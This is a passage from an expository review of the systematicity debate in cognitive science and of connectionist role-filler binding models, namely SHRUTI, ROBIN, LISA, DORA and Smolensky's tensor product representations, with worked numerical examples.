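More specific features, such as "John as the agent of loving Mary", fix this example. But with 100 people and 50 verbs, the original scheme needs 250 features, while the more specific one needs 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 for the agents alone. Even these features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". To distinguish every such pair, the network would need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that there are about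 as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Even unlimited features would not explain systematicity. In the network, "John-agent" and "John-patient" are separate primitives, no closer to each other than to "has a handle", so a network could have one and lack the other. They look related to us because we can read their labels. If the builder gives the features internal parts, so that the same "John" occurs in both, they become expressions with a syntax, and the system is then classical.

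### The dilemma

In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) states the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If it cannot explain why thought is systematic, it is not an adequate theory of cognitive architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with a syntax, it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic system, for example by simulating a Turing machine that manipulates structured expressions. But they think such a network would constrain psychology no more than biochemistry does, since biochemistry also describes processes that implement thought.

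They also consider a compromise that resembles some hybrids, in which representations have parts but the processes that connect them are associative. They trace this idea to David Hume and compare it to "having the can but not the opener", because association depends on how often two representations have occurred together, regardless of their parts. A hybrid avoids this objection only if its processes also respond to structure, as marker passing does when it checks the type of a link before crossing it.

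### Does the hardware matter?

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) reply that structure cannot be the real point of disagreement, because connectionists had been trying to build structured representations into networks since at least 1981. They accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology.

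Chater and Oaksford give the example of adding a million to a million, which most people can do in under a second. One correct method subtracts 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. That takes a million rounds, but neurons are so slow that a brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps per second. The hardware therefore rules out this method as a theory of how people add. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed the hundred-step limit, saying it excludes only the absurd idea that brains implement programs the way electronic computers do. Chater and Oaksford reply that the limit would exclude many classical algorithms even if it were ten or a hundred times higher.

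Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical system can also have soft constraints, because continuously varying magnitudes in its implementation can determine which rule fires. Chater and Oaksford's most important point for hybrids is that this gives up the independence of psychology from implementation, since a psychological theory should explain which rule fires. They seem right. Nobody could predict what ACT-R will recall, or how fast, from its chunks and rules alone. Activation therefore belongs in the psychological theory even when symbols supply all the structure.

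This makes the second half of the dilemma less damaging, since an implementation can be worth a psychologist's attention. The first half remains, because a network with no classical structure still needs some other explanation of systematicity.

### Does the argument prove too much?

*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) expands an objection that Chalmers published in 1990 as "the simplest refutation". Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a localist network cannot have a compositional semantics, and then say that distributed representation makes no difference. Every network is either localist or distributed, so their argument would imply that no network can have a compositional semantics. Yet everyone agrees that a network implementing a Turing machine can have one, and nothing in the argument exempts such a network. Chalmers compares adding the exemption afterwards to a scientist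 who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when someone mentions Earth, says that she meant any other planet.

Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that they were discussing only networks whose nodes, or groups of nodes, are themselves the representations. In a simulated Turing machine, the representations are the expressions on the simulated tape, and these do have parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) likewise defends the argument against Chalmers and other critics, although it concludes that the argument fails for a different reason. Chalmers considers a similar reading of the argument and objects that it assumes what is in dispute, that only classical parts could make a representation compositional.

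He tested that assumption with an experiment. A first network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. Each of the three positions could hold any of five words, which made 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 of the remaining active sentences correctly. Converting passives to actives worked equally well. The network never extracted "John" and "Michael" from the sentence, which a classical program would have to do first.

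The experiment is good evidence that a process can respond to structure without classical parts, but weaker evidence of systematicity. The first network had learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the second network handled anything new. Chalmers also concedes that people do not need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already replied to models of this kind in their 1990 response to Smolensky's vectors. They said that the problem was to explain how systematicity could be a law, not to show that a network can be systematic. A builder can wire a network so that it represents "*a* stands in relation *R* to *b*" if and only if it represents "*b* stands in relation *R* to *a*". The builder could just as easily pair the first thought with an unrelated one, such as a thought about the last of the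 Mohicans.

Chalmers answers that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. It is not an accident if normal development reliably produces the right wiring. A complete connectionist explanation would identify a property that makes networks systematic and then show that brains develop it under any reasonable conditions. In his view, connectionists had found such properties but had not explained how brains develop them. This is a fair description of what was missing, and it makes systematicity a problem for further research rather than an objection in principle to connectionism.

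Chalmers's answer offers little to hybrids with fixed, named nodes. He accepts the systematicity argument against localist networks, in which each concept has its own node. Such a network represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" in the same way, by activating the same three nodes. Chalmers avoids this problem by letting the pattern of activity for a concept change with the concept's position in the sentence, which an ordinary named node cannot do.

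### Gaps in classical systems

If the standard is necessity, classical theories may fail it too. Kenneth Aizawa made this charge, and Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, illustrate it by comparing two grammars. The following pair makes the same point:

- In the first grammar, a sentence is a name, then "loves", then a name. With John and Mary as the names, it produces all four possible sentences.
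- In the second, a sentence is either "John loves" followed by a name, or a name followed by "loves Mary". It produces "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary", but not "Mary loves John".

Both grammars build sentences from parts, and both let John and Mary each appear as lover or loved. A classical theorist therefore has to add the assumption that minds use grammars of the first kind. Phillips and Wilson compare this assumption to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits around the Earth. The circles fitted the observations but had no independent support. In *Categorial Compositionality II*, Phillips and Wilson (2011) point out a further assumption, that processes use the same arrangement as the representations they work on. If a representation puts "loves" before the two names and a process expects it after them, the process will not work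 on that representation.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the classical side by lowering the standard. They argue that a symbolic system can have gaps only if someone complicates it, for example by dividing the names into classes and restricting where each class may appear. Without such restrictions it is systematic by default, whereas a network is not. This is a real advantage for symbols, but it is weaker than the one Fodor and McLaughlin claimed, because a default is not a law. Critics who accept systematicity by default in grammars also cannot require networks to be systematic by necessity.

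Phillips and Wilson try to restore necessity with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them. They use the idea of a product. The product of a set of lovers and a set of loved ones is the set of all pairs, together with one map that returns the first member of a pair and one that returns the second. Suppose each input *x*, such as a heard sentence, has an agent and a patient. A product guarantees that there is exactly one map *u* from inputs to pairs for which

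first(*u*(*x*)) = agent(*x*) and second(*u*(*x*)) = patient(*x*).

That map is *u*(*x*) = (agent(*x*), patient(*x*)). A system that uses it to represent "John loves Mary" as (John, Mary) must represent "Mary loves John" as (Mary, John). The three sentences of the second grammar do not form a product, because none of them gives the pair (Mary, John). A stronger condition, an adjunction, also fixes the order within the pairs, so the system cannot put the lover first in one thought and second in another.

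This replaces a choice among grammars with one mathematical condition. But the derivation starts from maps that give the agent and patient of every input, including "Mary loves John". A mind that lacked systematicity might be unable to identify the agent in that sentence, so the derivation assumes part of what it was meant to explain. The condition also favours neither side, since Phillips and Wilson note that a grammar or a network of the right kind can form a product. *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* (Phillips and Wilson, 2016) still reports no consensus on what explains systematicity.

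### How systematic are people?

O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues (2014), in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, argue that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claim, though more systematic than the networks of the 1980s. One of their examples is the Wason selection task, in which people must decide what to check to find out whether a rule holds. They find this easy when the rule is that only people over 21 may drink, but do much worse when the same logical problem is stated abstractly. Content influences even trained scientists when they make simple conditional inferences. Readers also analyse "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" differently because of what they know about time and fruit.

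Classicists usually reply by distinguishing competence from performance. They say people have a systematic ability that they do not always manage to use. O'Reilly and colleagues respond that commercial symbolic programs are designed to have as few performance limits as possible, yet still have trouble with common sense. That suggests symbol manipulation leaves out something important about human thought, but it does not show that people lack the systematic ability.

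The card task result also counts against only one part of the argument, the claim that people reason uniformly with every inference of the same form. Someone who gets the abstract version wrong can still understand the rule, and can understand it with its two halves exchanged. The result therefore does not count against the claim that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

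O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people can sometimes ignore content. For example, people can learn algebra, and they can learn to notice that "light" changes meaning in the argument "A feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, so a feather cannot be dark." They can also tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it makes no sense.

They explain this by a trade-off. A table that stores a response to every situation handles exceptions well but cannot deal with a new case, while a system that processes each feature separately handles new combinations but misses exceptions. They propose that different parts of the brain lie at different points between these extremes, with the prefrontal cortex closest to processing features separately. They see a similar division in ACT-R, where memory retrieval guided by activation often supplies an answer with little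 effort, and slower, step-by-step symbolic processing takes over when retrieval fails. If they are right, a good hybrid should reproduce human limits as well as human abilities, giving quick answers that depend on content and slower ones that depend more on form.

### A complete list

Goodale and Mascarenhas use an example to distinguish behaving systematically from explaining systematicity. Suppose that every mind of a certain kind speaks a language with exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could behave perfectly by storing the four sentences as a list of unanalysed items, which might even be the most efficient method. But deleting *bRa* would leave an equally good list, so the list does not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences. An analysis into *a*, *b* and *R* explains this, because anything that can combine these parts freely has all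 four.

On this view, no score on a test of new sentences can meet the 1988 challenge by itself, and Goodale and Mascarenhas apply the point to a recent network whose behaviour they also tested. Behaviour is still evidence, because a network that only looked up answers in a list could not produce a sentence that was not on it. Chalmers's second network converted 50 sentences it had not trained on, so it was doing more than looking up answers. Such a result does not show why training produced that ability, or whether slightly different training would have produced it too.

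The symbolic analysis is also incomplete. It explains why a mind that has *a*, *b* and *R* as freely combinable parts can think all four thoughts, but not how minds come to have such parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists how nature produces only systematic minds, and a classical theory also needs an account of development or evolution to answer that question.

### What a hybrid would have to show

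In a hybrid whose symbols have slots, as ACT-R's chunks do, John and Mary can fill the slots for lover and loved in either order. The system is systematic by default, but only because of the slots. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore call it a classical system and treat its activations as part of the implementation. A builder who rejects that description has to show that the activations change what the system recalls or concludes, and that people's answers change in the same way.

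The activations must also leave the system able to form a thought even when it has trouble retrieving it. For example, the system may retrieve "John loves Mary" easily but fail to retrieve "Mary loves John" because that thought has too little activation. This is an ordinary lapse of memory if practice, a better cue or more time removes the difficulty. But if the system cannot form the thought however active its parts are, it has the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say no mind has.

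A network of fixed, named nodes without slots faces a harder task. It must link its one "John" node to the role of lover in one thought and the role of loved in another, without a separate node for each combination. When John's love for Mary and Bill's hatred of Sally are active together, it must keep each person with the right verb. The same mechanism must also work for people and roles that the network has never linked before. Otherwise, the network is limited to the combinations that someone has wired in, as a phrase book is limited to the sentences printed in it.

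## Binding roles to fillers by timing and by signature

A network with one node each for "John", "Mary" and "loves" gets the same input from "John loves Mary" as from "Mary loves John". In spreading activation, the next state depends only on the current activations, the weights and the input. These are the same for both sentences, so every later state is also the same. The network therefore cannot draw a conclusion from one sentence without drawing it from the other.

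Adding nodes for "lover" and "loved" does not help, because both sentences activate both nodes. Marking the role by level of activation, with 0.9 for the lover and 0.5 for the loved one, is unreliable because priming "Mary" could turn her into the lover. To solve this "binding problem", the network has to record which filler goes with which role separately from how active each one is.

One way to bind roles to fillers is to give each pairing its own node. Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, accept such nodes for facts in long-term memory, but not for facts that someone has only just read. They put the number of possible fillers in the hundreds of thousands, and every role would need that many nodes in advance because growing new links takes too long. A reader of Little Red Riding Hood understands at once why the wolf, hearing woodcutters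 nearby, decided to wait. To do so, the reader must infer in turn that the girl would scream, that the woodcutters would come, and that they might hurt the wolf. Each step needs new bindings within tens of milliseconds.

### Firing in the same time slot

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model, SHRUTI, binds roles to fillers by timing. Every active node fires a short pulse once per period, and a role node fires at the same moment as its filler. For example, with a period of 10 milliseconds and pulses of 1 millisecond, "John gave Mary a book" might have "John" and "giver" firing 1 millisecond into each period, "Mary" and "recipient" at 4 milliseconds, and "book" and "gift" at 7. The exact times don't matter, as long as each entity has its own time slot.

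A rule is a set of links between role nodes. The rule that recipients own what they receive links "recipient" to "owner" and "gift" to "possession". A second rule, that owners can sell what they own, links "owner" to "seller" and "possession" to "item for sale". A role node that receives a pulse fires one period later, and this delay keeps it in step:

| Period | Slot at 1 ms | Slot at 4 ms | Slot at 7 ms |
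|---|---|---|---|
| First (0–10 ms) | John, giver | Mary, recipient | book, gift |
| Second (10–20 ms) | John, giver | Mary, recipient, owner | book, gift, possession |
| Third (20–30 ms) | John, giver | Mary, recipient, owner, seller | book, gift, possession, item for sale |

"Recipient" fires at 4 milliseconds and sends a pulse to "owner". "Owner" fires at 14 milliseconds, just as "Mary" and "recipient" fire for the second time. The network now represents that Mary owns the book, although it has no link between "Mary" and "owner". "Giver" has no link to either role in owning, so the conclusion doesn't involve John. If the sentence had been "Mary gave John a book", the same six nodes would have fired in the first period, but "recipient" would have shared John's slot, and "owner" would have fired in that slot in the next period.

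SHRUTI stores a long-term fact as a small circuit that checks timing. For the fact that John gave Mary the book, the "give" node sends a steady signal to a fact node, which fires only if the signal continues uninterrupted for a whole period. Each pulse from a role node interrupts the signal unless the right filler fires at the same moment and blocks the pulse. If the question is whether Mary gave John the book, "giver" fires with "Mary", which interrupts the signal, so the fact node does not fire. If the question is whether John gave Mary anything, "gift" has no filler and does not fire, so the fact node still fires.

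### Why more knowledge does not slow it down

A serial program that looks for applicable rules has more to search as its rule base grows. In SHRUTI, each rule has its own links, so all the rules that apply pass on their pulses at once. The time for an inference is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the period, regardless of how many rules the network contains. However, the number of nodes and links grows in proportion to the number of rules and facts.

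In *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System*, Shastri (1992) reports simulated times that include synchronisation and handling several facts about one predicate. Given that John loves Susan and Susan loves Tom, SHRUTI takes 320 milliseconds to infer that John is jealous of Tom. With "John bought a Rolls-Royce" in long-term memory, it takes 140 milliseconds to confirm that fact, 420 to confirm that John owns a car and 740 to confirm that he can sell one.

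SHRUTI is this fast only because it draws a limited class of inferences. Shastri and Ajjanagadde write that a system that could draw every valid inference in time proportional to the length of the chain would be like a perpetual motion machine. They aim to explain "reflexive" reasoning, which readers do without noticing, and leave logic puzzles to some slower process.

### Three predicted limits

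The first limit is on the number of entities, since each needs its own slot. Shastri estimated it from recordings of cat visual cortex, in which groups of cells fired together with periods of 12 to 28 milliseconds, usually within 3 milliseconds of one another. A lead or lag of up to 3 milliseconds makes a slot 6 milliseconds wide, so the longest period can hold about five entities (28/6) without confusion. With slots of 4 milliseconds it would hold seven, and with slots of 3 milliseconds, the narrowest he thought likely, about ten.

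Shastri calls it remarkable that this range fits George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. The match is weak evidence, because slot widths between 3 and 6 milliseconds give limits anywhere from five to ten. Shastri also warns against confusing SHRUTI's working memory with the memory that span tasks measure, and he allows each module of a larger system its own limit. Jacques Sougné ran a more direct test. He built a related model and varied how many successive synchronies a reasoning problem required, and people's results seemed to confirm the predicted effect.

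The second limit is on the number of copies of a predicate. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pair of facts, that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, causes no trouble, because "loves" and "hates" have separate role nodes and the four people have separate slots. The trouble arises when John loves Mary and Mary loves John. With one set of role nodes, "lover" and "loved" each fire in both people's slots, which is also the pattern for two people who each love only themselves. *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony* (Mani and Shastri, 1992) gives each predicate a fixed number of copies, *k*. The number of nodes for a predicate then grows in proportion to *k*, and the number for a rule that answers queries in proportion to *k*², so three copies require three to nine times as many nodes as one. Shastri predicts that people have about three copies, based on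 this growth rather than on measurement.

The third limit is on depth, because timing errors add up along a chain. If the period is ten pulse widths, seven entities leave gaps of about 0.4 pulse widths between neighbouring pulses, so each pulse can drift by 0.2 before two may touch. If every link adds an error of up to 0.05, the drift could reach 0.2 after four steps. Five entities leave gaps of a full pulse width, which allows ten steps. These are worst cases, and replacing each node with a group of nodes would make the timing more reliable.

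### A number that travels

Trent Lange and Michael Dyer's ROBIN keeps ordinary activation and adds a second kind to identify fillers. In Lange and Dyer (1988), *Dynamic, Non-Local Role Bindings and Inferencing in a Localist Network*, every concept has a unique number called its signature. John's is 3.1, marijuana's is 6.8 and a cooking pot's is 9.2. Each role has binding nodes, and a role is bound to John when one of its binding nodes has an activation of 3.1. Links of weight 1 carry signatures unchanged from role to role, as SHRUTI's links carry pulses.

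The sentence about John, the dishwasher and the police shows why ROBIN needs both kinds of activation. "Pot" is ambiguous, so the role for the thing put inside has two binding nodes, one at 6.8 and one at 9.2. Both values spread along every path of inference, through being inside a dishwasher to getting clean, and through being inside something opaque to being hidden. Ordinary activation, which measures evidence, builds up on the concept nodes. It is higher for the cooking pot until the police are mentioned, and then higher for marijuana. If the next sentence is "They were coming over for dinner", it becomes higher for the cooking pot again. ROBIN never discards a candidate, so it can change its interpretation without repeating the inferences.

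Most marker-passing programs need a separate checker to choose among paths. ROBIN chooses by letting its network settle. Activations in a settling network don't record which concept fills which role, so ROBIN uses signatures to do this. Signatures behave like symbols, since the network copies them and what matters is whether two of them match. Their size has no meaning, so the signatures for marijuana and a cooking pot can't be compared as quantities.

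The weakness of signatures is that they must be very precise. If 100,000 concepts had signatures spread evenly between 0 and 10, neighbouring signatures would differ by 0.0001, and a tiny error would turn one concept into another. Shastri and Ajjanagadde argue that a neuron-like unit's output is too imprecise to encode a name or an address. Lange and Dyer expected the signature nodes to be the most controversial element of their model. They suggested that groups of pacemaker neurons might produce stable signatures, and planned to replace the single numbers with learned patterns that similar concepts would partly share. ROBIN avoids SHRUTI's limit on the number of entities, but for a psychologist this is also a drawback, because it doesn't explain why people lose track of a story with too many characters.

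The sentence must be parsed and its first bindings set before either model runs. In ROBIN, as Lange explains, the modeller sets these bindings by hand, and SHRUTI likewise starts with "giver" already in John's slot.

### LISA and the jealous lover

In SHRUTI and ROBIN, "lover" is a single node with nothing in common with "admirer". In *Distributed Representations of Structure*, Hummel and Holyoak (1997) wanted bindings that could also use similarity. They describe most earlier hybrids, including one that Holyoak had helped build, as a "marriage of convenience" between symbolic representations and connectionist settling, with no natural interface between them.

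Their model, LISA, has two layers. The bottom layer has units for features, so that John might be "human", "adult" and "male", and the role of lover might be "emotion", "positive" and "strong". The top layer has localist nodes for each person, each role, each pairing of a person with a role, and each whole proposition. When "John loves Sally" becomes active, its two pairings inhibit each other and fire in turn. The features of "John" fire together with those of "lover", and then the features of "Sally" fire with those of "loved". "Sally loves John" uses the same features with the timing swapped. The localist nodes are necessary because the timing lasts only while the proposition is active, and LISA also has to store the proposition.

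Hummel and Holyoak (2005), in *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, give this analogy:

- John loves Sally, Sally loves Bill, and John hates Bill.
- Susan loves Tom, and Tom loves Cathy.

LISA activates propositions from the first story, and their features excite whatever they match in the second. Whenever two nodes are active together, LISA strengthens a mapping connection between them. A simplified count of only the roles in loving shows how the right pairs emerge. John fires as a lover, which matches Susan and Tom. Sally fires as someone loved, which matches Tom and Cathy, and then as a lover, which matches Susan and Tom. Bill fires as someone loved, which matches Tom and Cathy.

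| | Susan | Tom | Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sally | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bill | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sally's strongest match is Tom. LISA favours one-to-one mappings, so Tom becomes unavailable to John and Bill. This leaves John with Susan and Bill with Cathy, even though features such as "male" favour matching John with Tom. The second story has no proposition about hating. When "John hates Bill" fires, the mapping connections activate "Susan" and "Cathy", and LISA recruits new units to join them to the roles of hater and hated. These units represent "Susan hates Cathy", a proposition that LISA was not given.

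The same features explain why people often fail to think of a useful analogy. In an experiment Mark Keane published in 1986, people tried to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A few days earlier, they had read a story with a parallel solution. Of those who read about a surgeon and a brain tumour, 88% recalled the story, compared with 12% of those who read about a general capturing a fortress. Once reminded of the story, about 86% found the solution in either case. LISA retrieves a story by matching features alone, which favours the surgeon story. When it maps the story onto the problem, it also uses connections it learns during the mapping, so structure counts for more.

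### How much LISA can hold

Hummel and Holyoak start from a rhythm of about 25 milliseconds and a timing precision of 4 to 6 milliseconds, which leaves room for four to six slots. These figures resemble Shastri's, but the predictions differ because each slot in LISA holds one pairing of a role and a filler. SHRUTI needs only three slots for the gift story, since everything true of Mary shares her slot. LISA would need seven to hold the same three facts at once, because the features of "recipient", "owner" and "seller" would merge into one pattern if those roles fired together.

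LISA therefore works on two or three propositions at a time and fails on some small problems. One problem is to match three boys with three dogs, and the boys' traits with the dogs' traits. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. Steve and Fido match because they have one trait each, so "smart" corresponds to "hungry", and the rest follows. College students can't reliably solve this and neither can LISA, because the meanings of the words don't help and the constraints don't fit into working memory together. But LISA can match the 1991 Gulf War with the Second World War, using about 100 propositions for each, because Saddam Hussein and Hitler share enough features to guide the mapping from the start. Its matches resemble those that people make most often.

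LISA has also predicted some new failures, which is harder than reproducing known ones. It predicted that people would draw more accurate inferences from a story whose propositions share many characters to a less connected story than in the other direction. T. T. Kubose, Holyoak and Hummel tested this in 2002 and found the predicted asymmetry.

SHRUTI and LISA may describe different kinds of thinking. *Toward an Integrated Account of Reflexive and Reflective Reasoning* (Hummel and Choplin, 2000) proposes that reflexive inferences come straight from knowledge in long-term memory, while reflective ones require an explicit mapping and therefore more attention and working memory.

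### Who wires the roles?

In both models, a person has to supply the role nodes. SHRUTI can bind a new individual to the role of owner without a new link, which a network of fixed nodes could not do. But a new verb needs new role nodes, and a new rule needs new links. Shastri and Ajjanagadde offer no way to learn either. They say only that the problem is no harder than learning any other structured representation in a network, but Wermter and Sun observe that such complex internal structures make learning more difficult. Hummel and Holyoak list the discovery of new relations among the important questions that LISA does not address.

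Leonidas Doumas, Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer took up this question in 2008 with DORA, a model that learns by comparison. When DORA compares a large dog with a large truck, the features they share receive input from both and become the most active. DORA recruits a new node and links it to those features. After enough comparisons, the node no longer represents fur or wheels, only being large. DORA learns "larger thing" and "smaller thing" in the same way. When these two roles repeatedly become active in turn, each with its own object, DORA joins them into the relation "larger than", which then applies to any pair of objects.

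DORA uses the same pool of features for roles and objects, so if a role and its filler fired together, it would be unclear which features belonged to which. DORA therefore fires them one directly after the other. The modeller still supplies the starting features, including the ones that register that one thing has more of some quantity than another, but no longer has to wire the relations themselves by hand. That is real progress, and a later version transferred what it had learned from the video game Breakout to Pong. It is less clear that comparing features could produce "owner", since ownership has no visible features for two owners to share.

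### Does the brain bind by synchrony?

The strongest early evidence came from Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, who reported in 1989 that cells in a cat's visual cortex fire in synchrony when a bar of light moves across its field of view. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest that the brain may use this synchrony to mark the cells as responding to one object. They claim only that the brain has the mechanism SHRUTI needs, not that it encodes facts and rules as SHRUTI does. Walter Freeman disputed even this limited claim in his commentary on the 1993 article, calling such periodic oscillation biologically implausible.

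Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued in 1999 that synchrony could at most signal a binding, and that some other process must first do the harder job of working out which features belong together. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner then tested the link between synchrony and binding directly by showing monkeys two overlapping gratings that look like either one moving pattern or two sliding surfaces. If synchrony binds features, cells that respond to the two gratings should synchronise more when the gratings form one pattern. In 2003 they reported that the cells did not.

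All of these studies concern vision, and binding by timing could fail there but still occur in language. There is some evidence, though, that the brain binds roles to fillers differently in sentences. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people who were reading sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". Activity in one part of the left temporal lobe varied with who did the hitting, and activity in a neighbouring part varied with who was hit. This suggests that the two roles have separate places, each of which can hold different fillers. Scans of this kind are far too slow to detect synchrony at 40 cycles a second, so timing could still play a part within or between these areas, but the result does not require it.

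The specific capacities that SHRUTI and LISA predict are therefore weakly supported. The behavioural experiments better support the broader claim that a limit on simultaneous bindings explains some failures of reasoning, and this claim could hold even if binding works by a different mechanism.

### Merely an implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept SHRUTI and reply that it implements a classical system, with time slots as its variables. This reply has considerable merit, because when SHRUTI represents "John loves Mary", the nodes for John, Mary and both roles are all active, and what happens next depends on how they are arranged. Shastri denied that SHRUTI is classical, and the title of a 1996 paper of his calls it "representational but non-classical". Its rules are paths along which pulses travel, so it has no separate mechanism that applies them, and it does not copy symbols into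 expressions or rewrite them.

Even if SHRUTI's structure is classical, its timing belongs in the psychological theory, as activation does in ACT-R. The rule that recipients become owners doesn't predict how many people a reader can keep apart, or explain why two facts about loving should be harder to hold in mind than one about loving and one about hating. The 1993 version of *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* derives such predictions from the rhythm of the nodes and the precision of their synchrony.

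SHRUTI is also a less typical hybrid because, in its basic form, it has no graded activation to weigh one reading against another. A node either fires or does not, and the continuous quantity that matters is time. Shastri (1999), in *Advances in SHRUTI*, adds rules and facts that count as evidence instead of proof, along with negation and ways to handle inconsistent beliefs. LISA needs both symbolic bindings and the shared features of a neural network from the outset. Without the bindings, it could not distinguish a lover from someone who is loved, and without the shared features, the Gulf War would be as hard to map as the boys and the dogs.

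### Timing models in 2026

When SHRUTI appeared, many doubted that any network could bind roles to fillers quickly enough to reason with them. Language models in 2026 routinely distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" and draw the right conclusions from each, without oscillating units or hand-built role nodes. Models based on timing are no longer needed to show that a network can bind roles to fillers, so SHRUTI, LISA and DORA now matter mainly as theories about people, whose mistakes and limits they were built to explain.

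Engineers have kept parts of the approach. In some networks, the part that reasons receives only relations between the inputs, such as whether two shapes match, and not the shapes themselves. These networks learn relational patterns quickly and apply them to unfamiliar inputs, without anyone having wired the relations by hand. Oscillation has also returned. In 2025 Takeru Miyato and colleagues presented networks of oscillating units that learn from examples which units should synchronise. These networks can separate the objects in an image and solve Sudoku puzzles. Their synchrony groups the parts of an object, as Gray and Singer's cells seemed to do, but it does not assign the roles of lover and loved.

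## Binding roles to fillers by vector arithmetic

SHRUTI separates the lover from the loved one by when nodes fire, and ROBIN by a number that it must copy exactly. Multiplication offers another solution to the binding problem. Each role and each filler becomes a vector, a list of activations over a group of units, and the product of a role vector and a filler vector represents their binding. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) worked out the general method in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted to encode the structure of a sentence in a pattern that a network could process all at once, because he expected a network that merely implemented a symbolic program to be as brittle as the program.

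### John and Mary in six numbers

In an invented example, three units represent people by the features "male", "female" and "adult", so John is (1, 0, 1) and Mary is (0, 1, 1). Two more units represent roles, with the lover as (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one as (0.8, −0.6). We compare two vectors by their dot product, which we get by multiplying them element by element and adding the results. Each role vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the two have a dot product of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with each other.

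To bind John to the role of lover, the network multiplies every element of his vector by every element of the role vector. The results fill a grid of 3 × 2 = 6 binding units. The network does the same for Mary and the role of loved one, then adds the two grids. In the table, each cell shows the activations of two binding units.

| | John as lover | Mary as loved one | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
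|---|---|---|---|---|
| male | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| female | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| adult | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.4, 0.2 |

The two sentences now have different patterns over the same six units. To find out who the lover is in "John loves Mary", the network takes the dot product of each row with the lover vector:

- male: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
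- female: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0
- adult: 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (1, 0, 1), which is John. The same step applied to "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1, 1), which is Mary. In general, a structure is the sum of its bindings,

**s** = Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ,

where ⊗ stands for multiplying every element by every element, and applying role *k* gives

**s** · **r**ₖ = Σ **f**ᵢ (**r**ᵢ · **r**ₖ).

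Every dot product in this sum is 0 except the one for role *k* itself, so only its filler remains.

If the role vectors overlap, the answer for one role also contains part of the other fillers. With (1, 0) as the vector for the loved one, the two roles have a dot product of 0.6, and asking for the lover returns John plus 0.6 of Mary. The network can still get an exact answer by using a different vector for the question. Here (0, 1.25) works, because its dot product is 1 with the lover's vector and 0 with the loved one's. Smolensky proves that such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

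That condition limits exact retrieval to as many roles as there are role units. With more roles, the answers get gradually worse. If the role vectors are random, the average intrusion between two of them is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of role units. Smolensky's formula gives an average of about 0.08 for 101 role units, and the intrusions add up to the strength of the right answer at about 13 bindings. He calls this estimate very conservative because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

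If each filler and each role is represented by its own single active unit, the grid becomes a set of nodes such as "John as lover" and "John as loved one". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such nodes have nothing in common except their labels. In the distributed version, John's vector contributes to both bindings, and the network can bind a person it has never represented before to either role without adding units.

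### Facts inside facts

Addition creates a new version of the problem of representing two facts at once. The sum for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" contains the same four bindings as the sum for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary". Both have John and Bill as lovers and Mary and Sally as loved ones, so the two sums are identical whatever vectors are used.

The remedy is to treat each whole fact as a filler and bind it to a further role. For "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally", the network multiplies the grid for the first fact by a vector for "effect" and the grid for the second by a vector for "cause". This also distinguishes the sentence from its reversal, which Hinton's list of features could not do. But each multiplication enlarges the grid. With 100 units for fillers and 10 for roles, a simple fact takes 1,000 binding units, a fact inside a fact takes 10,000, and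 *d* levels take

100 × 10^*d*.

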